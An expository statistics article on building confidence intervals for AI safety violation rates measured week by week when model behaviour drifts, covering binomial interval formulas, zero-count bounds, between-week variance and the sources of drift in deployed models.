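# Confidence intervals for AI safety rates measured over time when model behaviour drifts

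## Safety rates, windows and the standard binomial interval

A safety rate is the share of an AI model's outputs, or of its conversations with users, that a fixed grading procedure marks as violations of some rule. The rule may concern content, such as praise for an extremist group, or conduct, such as inventing the output of a tool that the model never ran. A widely used model produces far more outputs than anyone can grade, so its developer estimates the rate from a sample and adds an interval to show how far the estimate could plausibly be from the true value. The standard choice is a binomial interval, which treats every graded output as an independent trial with the same probability of a violation. It accounts only for the error that arises because the sampled outputs may differ by chance from the rest.

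Drift is any change over time in a deployed system's underlying safety rate. It can occur when developers revise system prompts (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), users make new kinds of requests, or the grading changes. When the rate drifts from week to week, a binomial interval around the average of several weeks can be too narrow, depending on which rate the interval is meant to describe. The binomial interval is still the place to start, because every wider interval also includes sampling error.

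### What a rate consists of

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured twenty kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic handled by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each kind, the numerator is the number of assistant turns (single replies by the model) that show it, and the denominator is the number examined. The grader, meaning the person, classifier or language model that assigns the labels, was OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, which labelled only the last reply in each conversation. The window, meaning the period whose sampled outputs go into one count, ran from 12 to 26 March 2026 and supplied about 700,000 conversations.

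Measured this way, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 assistant turns, or 0.32%. The rates per 100,000 turns were 110.2 for disallowed sexual content, 63.4 for harassment and 4.6 for extremism.

Changing any of these choices changes the measured rate, and the grading rule alone can change it a lot. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design and had a panel of three language models sort the replies. For the same replies, the refusal rate was 30.2% counting only direct and indirect refusals, 31.5% after adding replies with no usable content, and 47.3% after also adding replies that helped only in part.

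The denominator matters as much. If a conversation has ten assistant turns, each with an independent 0.32% chance of containing a fabricated fact, about 3.2% of such conversations will contain at least one. A rate per turn and a rate per conversation can therefore differ about tenfold for the same model behaviour.

Measuring risk requires both a count of violations and the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a violation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use automated driving to make this argument in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US federal rules require companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles, but the reports carry no exposure figure, so a company may report more crashes because its cars drive more miles. A study of Waymo's cars could compare their crashes with those of human drivers because the exposure was known, at 7.14 million miles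 driven with only riders aboard. That comparison holds only for similar roads and operating conditions. Similarly, if a chatbot's weekly violations rise from 100 to 150, it may have become less safe, or it may have 50% more users.

### The binomial model and its assumptions

Let n be the number of graded outputs in a sample, X the number of violations among them and p the true rate. Under the binomial model the probability of seeing exactly x violations is

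P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The count X then has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The natural estimate of p is the observed share p̂ = x/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p over repeated samples, is √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the sample size halves it.

The model rests on three assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent, meaning that whether one output is a violation does not change the probability that the next one is. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) samples the same prompts many times, models each failure as an independent trial, and calls this a practical approximation. Shared model state or transient faults in the serving system can make outputs fail together, and Broadwater warns that the error bars may then be too narrow.

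Repeating prompts is a common way to break independence. As a check on their benchmark, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse and ran each one five times. Seven models each refused all 75 times, with a reported 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%. That interval treats the 75 runs as independent trials. If the five runs of a prompt always agreed, there would in effect be only 15 trials, and the same formula would put the lower limit at 79.6%. The right lower limit is presumably somewhere between the two. Their main analysis does allow for clusters of related replies, but the width of the interval depends heavily on the choice of cluster. The odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, with an interval of 14.6 to 30.3 when prompts are the clusters and 5.7 to 77.6 when models are.

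The second assumption is that every sampled conversation has the same probability of a violation. Individual prompts can still differ greatly in risk, as a request for a poem and a request for a weapon design do. If the developer draws each conversation at random from a window's traffic, every draw has the same chance of a violation beforehand, equal to the average over that traffic. The assumption fails when this average changes between windows and the analyst pools them as if it were constant.

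The third assumption is that the sample represents the population the rate is meant to describe. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and they excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, API traffic, coding sessions and any conversation with an attached file. They describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic. No interval formula corrects for the excluded conversations, however large the sample.

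### Coverage and the four formulas

A 95% confidence interval is a procedure for turning a sample into a range, and the 95% describes the procedure, not any single range. Coverage is how often, over repeated sampling, the range contains the quantity being estimated. For a binomial rate p and sample size n, one can calculate coverage exactly by adding up the probabilities of all counts x whose intervals contain p. Ideally the sum is close to the nominal 95% for any p and n.

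*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports this calculation for the intervals in common use, four of which matter here. In the formulas below, κ is 1.96 and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and B(q; a, b) is the q-th quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which any statistics package can compute.

The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors:

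p̂ ± κ √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval consists of every candidate rate p that lies within κ standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate instead of at p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(x + κ²/2)/(n + κ²) ± [κ√n/(n + κ²)] · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + κ²/(4n))

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count of x or more would have probability α/2, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count of x or fewer would:

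B(α/2; x, n − x + 1) to B(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x)

The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a standard prior distribution for p, the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and takes the central 95% of the updated distribution:

B(α/2; x + ½, n − x + ½) to B(1 − α/2; x + ½, n − x + ½)

When x = 0, the lower limit of both the Clopper–Pearson and the Jeffreys interval is set at 0.

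The four intervals are nearly the same when there are hundreds of violations. They differ more when there are only a few, as these 95% limits for a sample of 5,000 show.

| Interval | 3 violations in 5,000 | 0 violations in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.008% to 0.128% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.020% to 0.176% | 0% to 0.077% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.012% to 0.175% | 0% to 0.074% |
| Jeffreys | 0.017% to 0.160% | 0% to 0.050% |

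The Wald limits are wrong in both columns, because a rate cannot be negative and 5,000 conversations without a violation do not prove that violations never happen. The interval's coverage is also erratic. For a true rate of 0.5%, which is typical of the rates discussed here, Brown and colleagues find that coverage climbs to 0.945 at n = 591 and then drops to 0.792 at n = 592.

The drop occurs because Wald intervals from samples with exactly one violation stop covering the true rate of 0.5%. Their upper limit is roughly 2.958/n, which is 0.5006% for n = 591 and 0.4997% for n = 592. About 15% of all samples contain exactly one violation, so the extra observation lowers coverage by about 15 percentage points. About 5% of samples contain no violations, and their interval, 0 to 0, excludes the true rate at either sample size. Coverage recovers as n grows, then drops again at 954, at 1,279 and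 so on. Even when the sample is large enough to contain ten or more violations on average, Wald coverage can fall to about 0.905, compared with 0.938 for Wilson.

The better intervals also have weaknesses. Wilson coverage dips to about 0.838 when the true rate is close to 0.1765/n. In a sample of 5,000 that is 3.5 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm content was 3.7, so safety teams do encounter rates in this range. The Clopper–Pearson interval never falls below its nominal coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they find both very similar to the Agresti–Coull interval, a Wald-style range around the Wilson centre, and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is simpler. Wilson is a sensible default for weekly safety data, but Clopper–Pearson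 is the better choice when the count is tiny and someone needs guaranteed coverage.

### When the sample contains no violations

Samples often contain no cases of a rare category. At GPT-5.4's extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 turns would contain no cases about four times out of five. The useful result is then an upper limit on the true rate.

If the rate is p, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, for any series of more than 30 patients. For zero violations in 5,000 conversations, it gives an upper bound of 0.06%, or 60 per 100,000.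 This bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts half the risk there, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n, the 0.074% in the table.

Small samples give much wider intervals. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models an account by a distressed, injured user and checked whether the replies asked if the user was safe. Through the API, no model asked in any of its 30 replies. The 95% Wilson interval for each model runs from 0 to 11.4%, and it applies only to this account because the study used no other.

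The same reasoning can set a detection limit in advance. Williams and colleagues wanted to claim that GPT-5.4 had shown no new kind of misbehaviour above some rate. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 sampled conversations, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds with a combined error of 5%. The binomial model then gives a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected cases, below which the audit could have missed a new kind of misbehaviour.

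Upper bounds work poorly as estimates in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when the bounds feed into a further prediction or decision. Suppose a team checks 5,000 conversations for twenty kinds of violation and finds none. Each kind then has an upper bound of 0.06%, and adding the twenty bounds suggests a total rate as high as 1.2%. But because none of the 5,000 conversations contained a violation of any kind, the data support a bound of 0.06% on the total as well. The paper recommends putting existing knowledge into the prior and carrying the full range of uncertainty into later calculations.

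### Binomial error bars in current safety work

Recent measurements of model behaviour rely heavily on these formulas. Weidener and colleagues use Wilson intervals for all their proportions because their rates are often close to 0 or 1, where the intervals' coverage stays near nominal. Lee and colleagues report a Wilson interval for every combination of model, interface and behaviour. Outside safety, Lee and Kang (2026) use Wilson intervals in *LatentMD*, a benchmark of formatting errors, and modestly describe them as "descriptive binomial uncertainty over prompt instances".

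Williams and colleagues draw error bars of one Bernoulli standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), for production traffic, and they also put binomial error bars on their weekly rates. The Wald formula multiplies this standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. One standard error on either side of the estimate gives only roughly 68% confidence, so a reader who mistakes the bars for a 95% interval will think the estimate is about twice as precise as it is. The extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000 in about 700,000 conversations corresponds to about 32 labelled replies. Its standard error is 0.8 per 100,000, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3.3 to 6.5 per 100,000.

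Drift is a bigger problem for production measurements than for benchmarks. A benchmark runs a fixed set of prompts through a model over a few days, so the rate has little time to change, and the main concern is dependence between replies to the same prompt. A production measurement may span weeks or months of changing traffic. The sample for GPT-5, an earlier model in the same OpenAI study, ran from August to November 2025, and a single binomial error bar over such a period assumes that the rate was constant throughout.

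### Eight weeks of graded conversations

Suppose a developer draws 5,000 conversations at random from each of eight consecutive weeks, and the same grader marks each one as a violation or not.

| Week | Violations in 5,000 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.40% | 0.26% to 0.62% |
| 2 | 26 | 0.52% | 0.36% to 0.76% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.36% | 0.23% to 0.57% |
| 4 | 35 | 0.70% | 0.50% to 0.97% |
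| 5 | 52 | 1.04% | 0.79% to 1.36% |
| 6 | 31 | 0.62% | 0.44% to 0.88% |
| 7 | 24 | 0.48% | 0.32% to 0.71% |
| 8 | 34 | 0.68% | 0.49% to 0.95% |
| All | 240 in 40,000 | 0.60% | 0.53% to 0.68% |

For the pooled row, x = 240 and n = 40,000. The Wilson centre is 241.92/40,003.84, or 0.605%, and the half-width is 0.076 percentage points, so the interval is 0.53% to 0.68%. With this many violations, using any of the other three formulas instead changes each limit by at most 0.01 percentage points.

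The pooled interval is narrow, but it fits week 5 badly. At a constant rate of 0.60%, a week would produce 30 violations on average, and week 5 produced 52. The interval for week 5 alone starts at 0.79%, above the top of the pooled interval. Picking the highest of eight weeks exaggerates the surprise, so the gap needs a proper test before anyone draws conclusions from it. Grading four times as many conversations would have halved the width of the pooled interval without bringing week 5 any closer to the other weeks. If all eight weeks shared one rate, 0.53% to 0.68% is a sound range for it. Otherwise, 0.60% is an average of different rates, and the developer has to decide which rate the interval should describe.

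## Which rate the interval is meant to cover

A developer can use eight weeks of graded conversations to estimate at least four different rates, which are equal only if the underlying rate never changes.

### Four rates and the decisions that need them

The measured-period average is the violation rate over the weeks sampled, so later changes in the model's behaviour don't affect it. A developer needs it to report on past behaviour, for example to tell a regulator how many violating conversations users had. If the system handled a million conversations in each of the eight weeks, a rate of 0.60% means about 48,000 violating conversations, and the pooled interval of 0.53% to 0.68% corresponds to about 42,000 to 54,000.

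The long-run rate is the mean of the process that generates the weekly rates, if that process has a stable mean. A company choosing between two models for a year of use needs the long-run rate of each. Eight weeks may be better or worse than usual, so an interval for the long-run rate has to allow for that as well as sampling error.

The current rate is the underlying rate in the latest week. It matters to a team deciding whether to reverse a recent change to the system prompt. In the example, the sample from week 8 alone gives 0.68%, with a binomial interval of 0.49% to 0.95%. The pooled interval is a third as wide because it draws on eight times as many conversations, but seven-eighths of those conversations come from earlier weeks, when the rate may have been different.

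Next week's rate matters for planning, such as deciding how many people should review reported conversations. With a million conversations a week, a rate of 0.60% means 6,000 violations, while a repeat of week 5 would mean 10,400. Even a team that knew the long-run rate could not know next week's rate exactly, because weekly rates vary around the long-run rate.

How useful the earlier weeks are for estimating the current rate and next week's rate depends on how quickly the rate changes from week to week. The measured-period average and the long-run rate are simpler to compare, because the same pooled estimate of 0.60% can be used for both and only its variance differs.

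### The variance when the weeks are fixed

Suppose that the developer wants the measured-period average. The eight weeks are then given, and their underlying rates are fixed numbers, although nobody knows them. Let pₜ be the rate in week t, nₜ the number of conversations graded that week, and N the total number graded. The count of violations in week t has variance nₜpₜ(1 − pₜ). The weekly samples are independent, so the variances add up:

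Variance of the total count = Σ nₜpₜ − Σ nₜpₜ²

Now let p̄ = Σ nₜpₜ/N be the average rate, and let V = Σ nₜ(pₜ − p̄)²/N be the weighted variance of the weekly rates around it. The first sum equals Np̄ and the second equals N(p̄² + V). Substituting these and dividing by N² gives the variance of the pooled estimate:

[p̄(1 − p̄) − V]/N

The binomial formula is the same expression without V. Because V cannot be negative, the true variance never exceeds the binomial variance, so drift makes the pooled estimate slightly more precise than the binomial formula implies.

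Nedelman and Wallenius (1986), in *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, point out that many authors have called this result surprising. An extreme case makes it less so. If every conversation in one week were a violation and none in the next week were, a sample of 100 from each week would always contain exactly 100 violations in 200. The estimate would have no sampling error, even though the rate had changed as much as it could. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, relate the formula to survey sampling, where a stratified sample, which takes a set number of people from each community, is more precise than a simple random sample. Taking a set number of conversations from each week is likewise stratified sampling, with the weeks as strata.

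In the running data, subtracting V lowers the variance by less than 0.1%, and the standard error is 0.039 percentage points either way. This is because V is much smaller than p̄(1 − p̄), which is about 0.006. The observed weekly rates have a variance of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, which overstates V because it includes sampling error.

A smaller variance does not by itself guarantee coverage, especially when the count is low. Hoeffding (1956) proved a stronger result in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. Among all sets of independent trials with the same average probability, those with equal probabilities give the count the lowest chance of falling in any range that includes its expected value. The binomial model is therefore the worst case for an analyst who wants the count to stay near its mean.

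Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, show that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its coverage for the average of unequal probabilities at any confidence level of 50% or more. The rule of three for samples with no violations also still holds, because for a given average rate, a sample with no violations is most likely when all the probabilities are equal.

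The one-sided lower limit has a flaw, though it is too small to matter to a safety team. With exactly one violation in n trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit is about 0.0513/n, but the highest limit that is valid for unequal probabilities is 0.05/n. Mattner and Tasto calculate that coverage can fall to about 94.9% in the unusual case where only one conversation has any risk of a violation. They found several papers that wrongly claimed full validity and traced the error to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's article. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) has since given a formula for the best possible one-sided limits at every confidence level.

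The binomial interval is therefore safe for the average rate over the measured period, even when the rate drifts, provided that the developer samples conversations at random within each week and the labels are independent. The labels would not be independent if, for example, a grader became stricter for one whole batch.

### The variance when the weeks could have been different

An interval for the long-run rate has to account for a second source of error, the variation in the rate from week to week. Suppose the weekly rates pₜ are independent, each with mean μ (the long-run rate) and variance τ² (the between-window variance). The developer grades n conversations in each of T weeks.

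If the rate in week t is pₜ, the observed share of violations has mean pₜ and variance pₜ(1 − pₜ)/n. Its total variance is the variance of that mean plus the average of that variance:

τ² + E[pₜ(1 − pₜ)]/n

Here E stands for the average over the process. Since E[pₜ²] = μ² + τ², the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) is μ(1 − μ) − τ². The pooled estimate is the mean of T independent weekly shares, so its variance is

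[τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/n]/T

Dividing this by the binomial variance, μ(1 − μ)/(nT), gives the factor by which the binomial formula falls short:

1 + (n − 1)τ²/(μ(1 − μ))

In the running data, subtracting the expected sampling variance from the observed variance between weeks gives an estimate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ for τ². The standard deviation τ is therefore about 0.19 percentage points, which is large relative to the average rate of 0.60%, though eight weeks of data give only a rough estimate of it. With n = 5,000, the factor is 3.9. The standard error rises from 0.039 to 0.077 percentage points, so an interval for the long-run rate should be at least twice as wide as the binomial one. The 40,000 graded conversations estimate the long-run rate about as precisely as 10,000 independent ones would.

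The ratio τ²/(μ(1 − μ)) is also the correlation between the labels of two conversations from the same week. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the variance of the total of n events with average correlation r as the binomial variance times 1 + r(n − 1). In the example r is only 0.0006, too small to notice by comparing pairs of conversations, but each conversation shares this correlation with 4,999 others, so the variance is about four times the binomial variance.

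Benchmarks raise the same choice of target. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, consider tests that ask several questions about each passage of text, where a model does better on some passages than others. Their statistical model has one parameter for performance on each passage's questions and another for overall performance, and they aim to estimate the overall parameter. A passage corresponds to a week, and overall performance to the long-run rate.

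### Why the same drift lowers one variance and raises the other

The two results don't contradict each other. Each variance has one part that comes from sampling within weeks and another that comes from differences between weeks. Throughout, μ and τ² are the mean and variance of the weekly rates. The sampling part is always (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/N, and only the part from differences between weeks changes.

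| Calculation | Part due to differences between weeks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | τ²/N | τ²/40,000 |
| Measured-period average | 0 | 0 |
| Long-run rate | τ²/T | τ²/8 |

The binomial formula assumes that each of the 40,000 graded conversations comes from a week picked at random. Such a sample could contain too many conversations from week 5, and this randomness in the weekly counts adds τ²/40,000 to the variance. The developer instead took exactly 5,000 conversations from every week, so the weekly counts were fixed and the term disappears.

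For the long-run rate, the weekly rates are themselves a random sample of only eight, so the between-week variance τ² is divided by 8, not by the 40,000 conversations. All 5,000 conversations from week 5 share whatever made that week bad, so grading more of them improves the estimate of that week's rate but doesn't show how often such weeks occur.

Extra labels therefore cannot reduce the variance for the long-run rate below τ²/T. The table shows the standard errors from the two formulas, in percentage points, for several designs, assuming μ = 0.60% and τ² = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

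| Weeks | Labels per week | Binomial formula | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.069 |
| 8 | No limit | 0 | 0.066 |
| 16 | 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 32 | 1,250 | 0.039 | 0.051 |

Quadrupling the labels in the same eight weeks lowers the true standard error by about a tenth, whereas the binomial formula gives a reduction of half. Spreading the original 40,000 labels over 32 weeks lowers the true standard error by a third without any extra grading. The last two rows depend on the weekly rates being independent. If bad weeks tend to follow one another, additional weeks add less new information than the table indicates.

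### Poisson, Lexis and the stability of statistical series

Statisticians worked on this problem in the nineteenth century, when governments began to publish yearly figures on births, deaths and crime. Siméon Denis Poisson studied independent trials whose chances differ from one trial to the next. His main result was that, with enough trials, the observed share of events comes as close as one likes to the mean of the chances. Chebyshev's *Démonstration Élémentaire d'une Proposition Générale de la Théorie des Probabilités* (1846) set out to prove this by elementary means. The pooled rate therefore converges on the measured-period average even when the underlying rate changes.

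In the 1870s, the German statistician and economist Wilhelm Lexis asked whether a constant probability lay behind the published series. As Heiss recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm*, Adolphe Quetelet and others had asserted with little evidence that such figures were stable from year to year. Lexis found that social data rarely, if ever, meet the conditions for treating them as random samples from one stable distribution.

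Later writers sorted the possibilities into three schemes. In a Bernoulli series, every trial in every sample has the same chance. In a Poisson series, the chances differ within a sample, but each sample contains the same mixture of them, and the totals vary less than binomial counts do. In a Lexis series, the chance is constant within each sample but differs between samples, so the totals vary more than binomial counts do. One of Heiss's examples is sets of observations made at successive times, which is how a developer collects weekly safety data. Lexis's own measure, the Lexis quotient, is a precursor of the dispersion ratio. Its expected value is 1 when the samples share one chance, and values well above 1 suggest a Lexis series.

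Whether eight weeks of safety data follow the Poisson or the Lexis scheme depends on what the developer imagines repeating. The Poisson scheme applies if the developer imagines grading new random samples from the same eight weeks, because the weekly rates stay the same, and the Lexis scheme applies if the developer imagines a different eight weeks. *A probabilistic scheme with uniform correlation structure* (Calabrese, 2013) connects both schemes to survey research, where the Poisson scheme corresponds to stratified sampling and the Lexis scheme is a form of two-stage sampling, which randomly selects groups and then members within them.

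Calabrese also describes a mixed scheme, proposed by Julian Coolidge in 1921, in which chances differ both within and between samples. Weekly safety samples with a fixed quota of conversations on each topic would fit this scheme. The quotas reduce the variance of the counts and drift between weeks increases it, but as the samples grow, the increase outweighs the reduction. This is why counts that vary less than binomial counts are rare in practice.

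According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, excess variation can mean either that the chance differs between the populations sampled or that events within a sample are positively correlated. A bad week for a chatbot could therefore reflect a change in the model, or a grader whose errors on a batch all went in the same direction. Some series show little excess variation. The same textbook reports that the sex ratio at birth in one locality follows the binomial formula closely over successive periods. For a series like that, τ² is close to zero, and the binomial interval can also be used for the long-run rate.

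### Equal weeks or equal conversations

With 5,000 labels from each week, the pooled estimate weights every week equally, however many conversations users had, so it estimates the average of the weekly violation rates. The share of all conversations that were violations instead weights each week's rate by its number of conversations.

Suppose week 5 had three times the traffic of any other week. The traffic-weighted rate is then 0.69% instead of 0.60%, just above the top of the pooled binomial interval. A regulator who wants to know how many people saw a violation needs the 0.69% figure, while an engineer who wants to know how the system did in an average week needs the 0.60% figure.

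Reweighting also affects precision. If week t has weight wₜ and the weights add up to 1, the variance with the weeks fixed is Σ wₜ²pₜ(1 − pₜ)/nₜ. In this example the standard error is 0.051 percentage points, compared with the 0.041 that the binomial formula gives for a rate of 0.69% and 40,000 labels. The binomial variance is guaranteed to be large enough only when each week's weight equals its share of the labels. A developer who wants the traffic-weighted rate can restore this guarantee by grading the same fraction of conversations every week.

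Simple pooling is hardest to interpret when the number of labels per week is neither constant nor proportional to traffic. If the developer had reacted to week 5 by grading 20,000 conversations from that week, and had found the same 1.04% rate in them, the pooled estimate would have been 396 violations in 55,000, or 0.72%. That estimate would weight each week by how many of its conversations were graded.

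For the long-run rate, there is also a statistical reason to change the weights. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) combines results from trials that each involve a single patient. It multiplies each patient's counts by 1/[1 + (nⱼ − 1)ρ], where nⱼ is the number of observations on patient j and ρ plays the role of τ²/(μ(1 − μ)). When ρ is zero, a patient's influence on the estimate is proportional to nⱼ. As ρ grows, the patients' influence becomes nearly equal, because many observations on one patient still describe only that patient. With the values from the running data, a week with 20,000 labels would get only 1.24 times the weight of a week with 5,000.

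These weights improve precision only if the number of labels is unrelated to the rate. If a method for evading a chatbot's safeguards spreads on social media, it could raise traffic and violations in the same week. When the sample grows with traffic, moving towards equal weights changes the target from the average conversation to the average week, and the estimate falls. The developer should decide which rate it wants before choosing weights for precision.

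### Whether there is a population of weeks

The variance for the long-run rate is calculated as if the eight weeks were draws from a process that could have produced others. One can object that no such process exists, because a deployed model has only one history. Its developers revise it, its users change their habits, and the weeks come in a fixed order that nobody selected at random. There is no list of possible weeks to sample from, as there is of households for a poll. On this view, μ and τ² are not properties of the system, so an interval for μ describes nothing real.

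The objection does not affect an interval for the measured-period average, or one for the current rate that uses only the latest week's sample. Both rates belong to weeks that have already happened, and random sampling within those weeks is enough to justify the intervals. The objection does apply to the random-weeks model, which allows rates to vary but assumes that their mean and spread are constant. This is a weaker form of Quetelet's assumption that the rates themselves are constant, but it also needs evidence.

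Dropping the random-weeks model does not remove the need for assumptions about drift. A company that uses last quarter's rate to choose an AI model for next year is assuming that next year will resemble last quarter. If it attaches a binomial interval to that forecast, it is in effect using the random-weeks model with τ² set to zero, and the running data give little support to that value. An interval for the long-run rate or for next week's rate is therefore a modelling claim that the developer has to defend.

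The claim that future weeks will resemble past ones has to be defended with specifics. It is plausible when the same model stays in service, the weekly rates show no trend, and any coming changes are of the same kind as those already in the data, such as routine edits to the system prompt. It fails when the model is replaced, because the earlier weeks may provide little information about the new model's rate. It also fails when the rate rises steadily, because a rising rate has no long-run mean to estimate.

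Single events are harder to judge. Suppose a faulty update caused the spike in week 5 and engineers have since fixed it. Without that week, the average falls to 0.54%, and the estimate of τ falls from 0.19 to about 0.09 percentage points. Leaving the week out is reasonable if the developer has a record of the fault and good reason to think similar faults will not recur. If they turn up every few months, the week is part of the process being measured. Dropping it merely because it was the highest of the eight would understate both the rate and its uncertainty.

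A developer who cannot defend any of this can still publish the average for the measured period with a binomial interval, as long as the wording limits the claim to that period. For example, the sample supports "Between weeks 1 and 8, 0.60% of conversations were violations" if traffic was even across the weeks. If the developer instead writes "The model's violation rate is 0.60%", readers may apply the figure to future conversations, and the binomial interval is too narrow for that.

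## Setting up the windows, the sample and the grading

A rise in weekly violations looks the same whether the model, the traffic or the grader caused it, so a developer who wants to tell these causes apart has to design the sampling and grading to separate them.

### What can move a measured rate

Companies adjust a deployed product more often than they release new models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant in spring 2026 to three such adjustments. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line limiting reply length to the system prompt, and removed the line on 20 April.

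Weeks of testing had found no harm from that line, but engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic was measuring coding quality and reports no safety rates, but prompts and settings like these can also affect safety rates.

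Providers may change a model without telling outside customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each request consisted of the letter "x", and the researchers recorded the log probabilities returned for the most likely first tokens of the reply. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches, so the researchers compared average values between adjacent stretches of 24 requests. They flagged a change only if the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent mean.

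They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 12% chance of at least one in eight weeks. Detected changes ranged from none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. A shift in the probabilities after "x" may have no effect on safety. The study is therefore better evidence that endpoints change without notice than that safety rates drift.

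Faults in the serving system can change behaviour while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests starting on 5 August 2025. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

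Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests had triple the usual violation rate of 0.60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would be 0.61%, and a sample of 5,000 would not reveal the difference. With 16% misrouted, it would be 0.79%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a developer counting individual replies could not treat those from one conversation as independent. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

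A change in what users ask for can have an equally large effect. Suppose 10% of conversations are role-play, with a violation rate of 3.3%, and the rest have a rate of 0.3%. The overall rate is 0.60%. If role-play grows to 20% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 0.90%, even though the model behaves as before in both groups. A developer who records the topic of each conversation can recalculate every week's rate for a standard mix of topics. In this example, using the original mix of 10% role-play gives 0.60% both times.

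Even the date can affect test results. Many models come with a chat template, code that formats a conversation for the model, and many templates insert the current date before the user's message. With such a template, an unchanged test sends a different prompt every day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied only this date for six open models on four benchmarks. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only about 2 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out.

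The same researchers also measured over-refusal, using 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. No date from 2024 to 2026 changed any model's refusal rate significantly, though some distant dates did. Llama-3.2-3B refused 6% of the harmless prompts at the baseline date and 18% to 22% at dates such as 1963. With only 100 prompts, the study could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points at ordinary dates. Still, the results suggest that the date is unlikely to explain a large weekly swing in over-refusal.

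### Live traffic and fixed prompts

A sample of live traffic measures what users experienced, so it is the natural basis for all four rates described earlier. But those rates can change because the model changed or because the traffic did. The alternative is to run a fixed set of prompts in every window, so that the traffic cannot affect the result.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They put the same 100 sensitive questions to each version and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. Because they tested only two announced versions of each model, they could not tell whether behaviour also changed in between. *ChatLog* (2023) re-ran questions from 21 benchmarks both monthly and daily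 to detect such changes.

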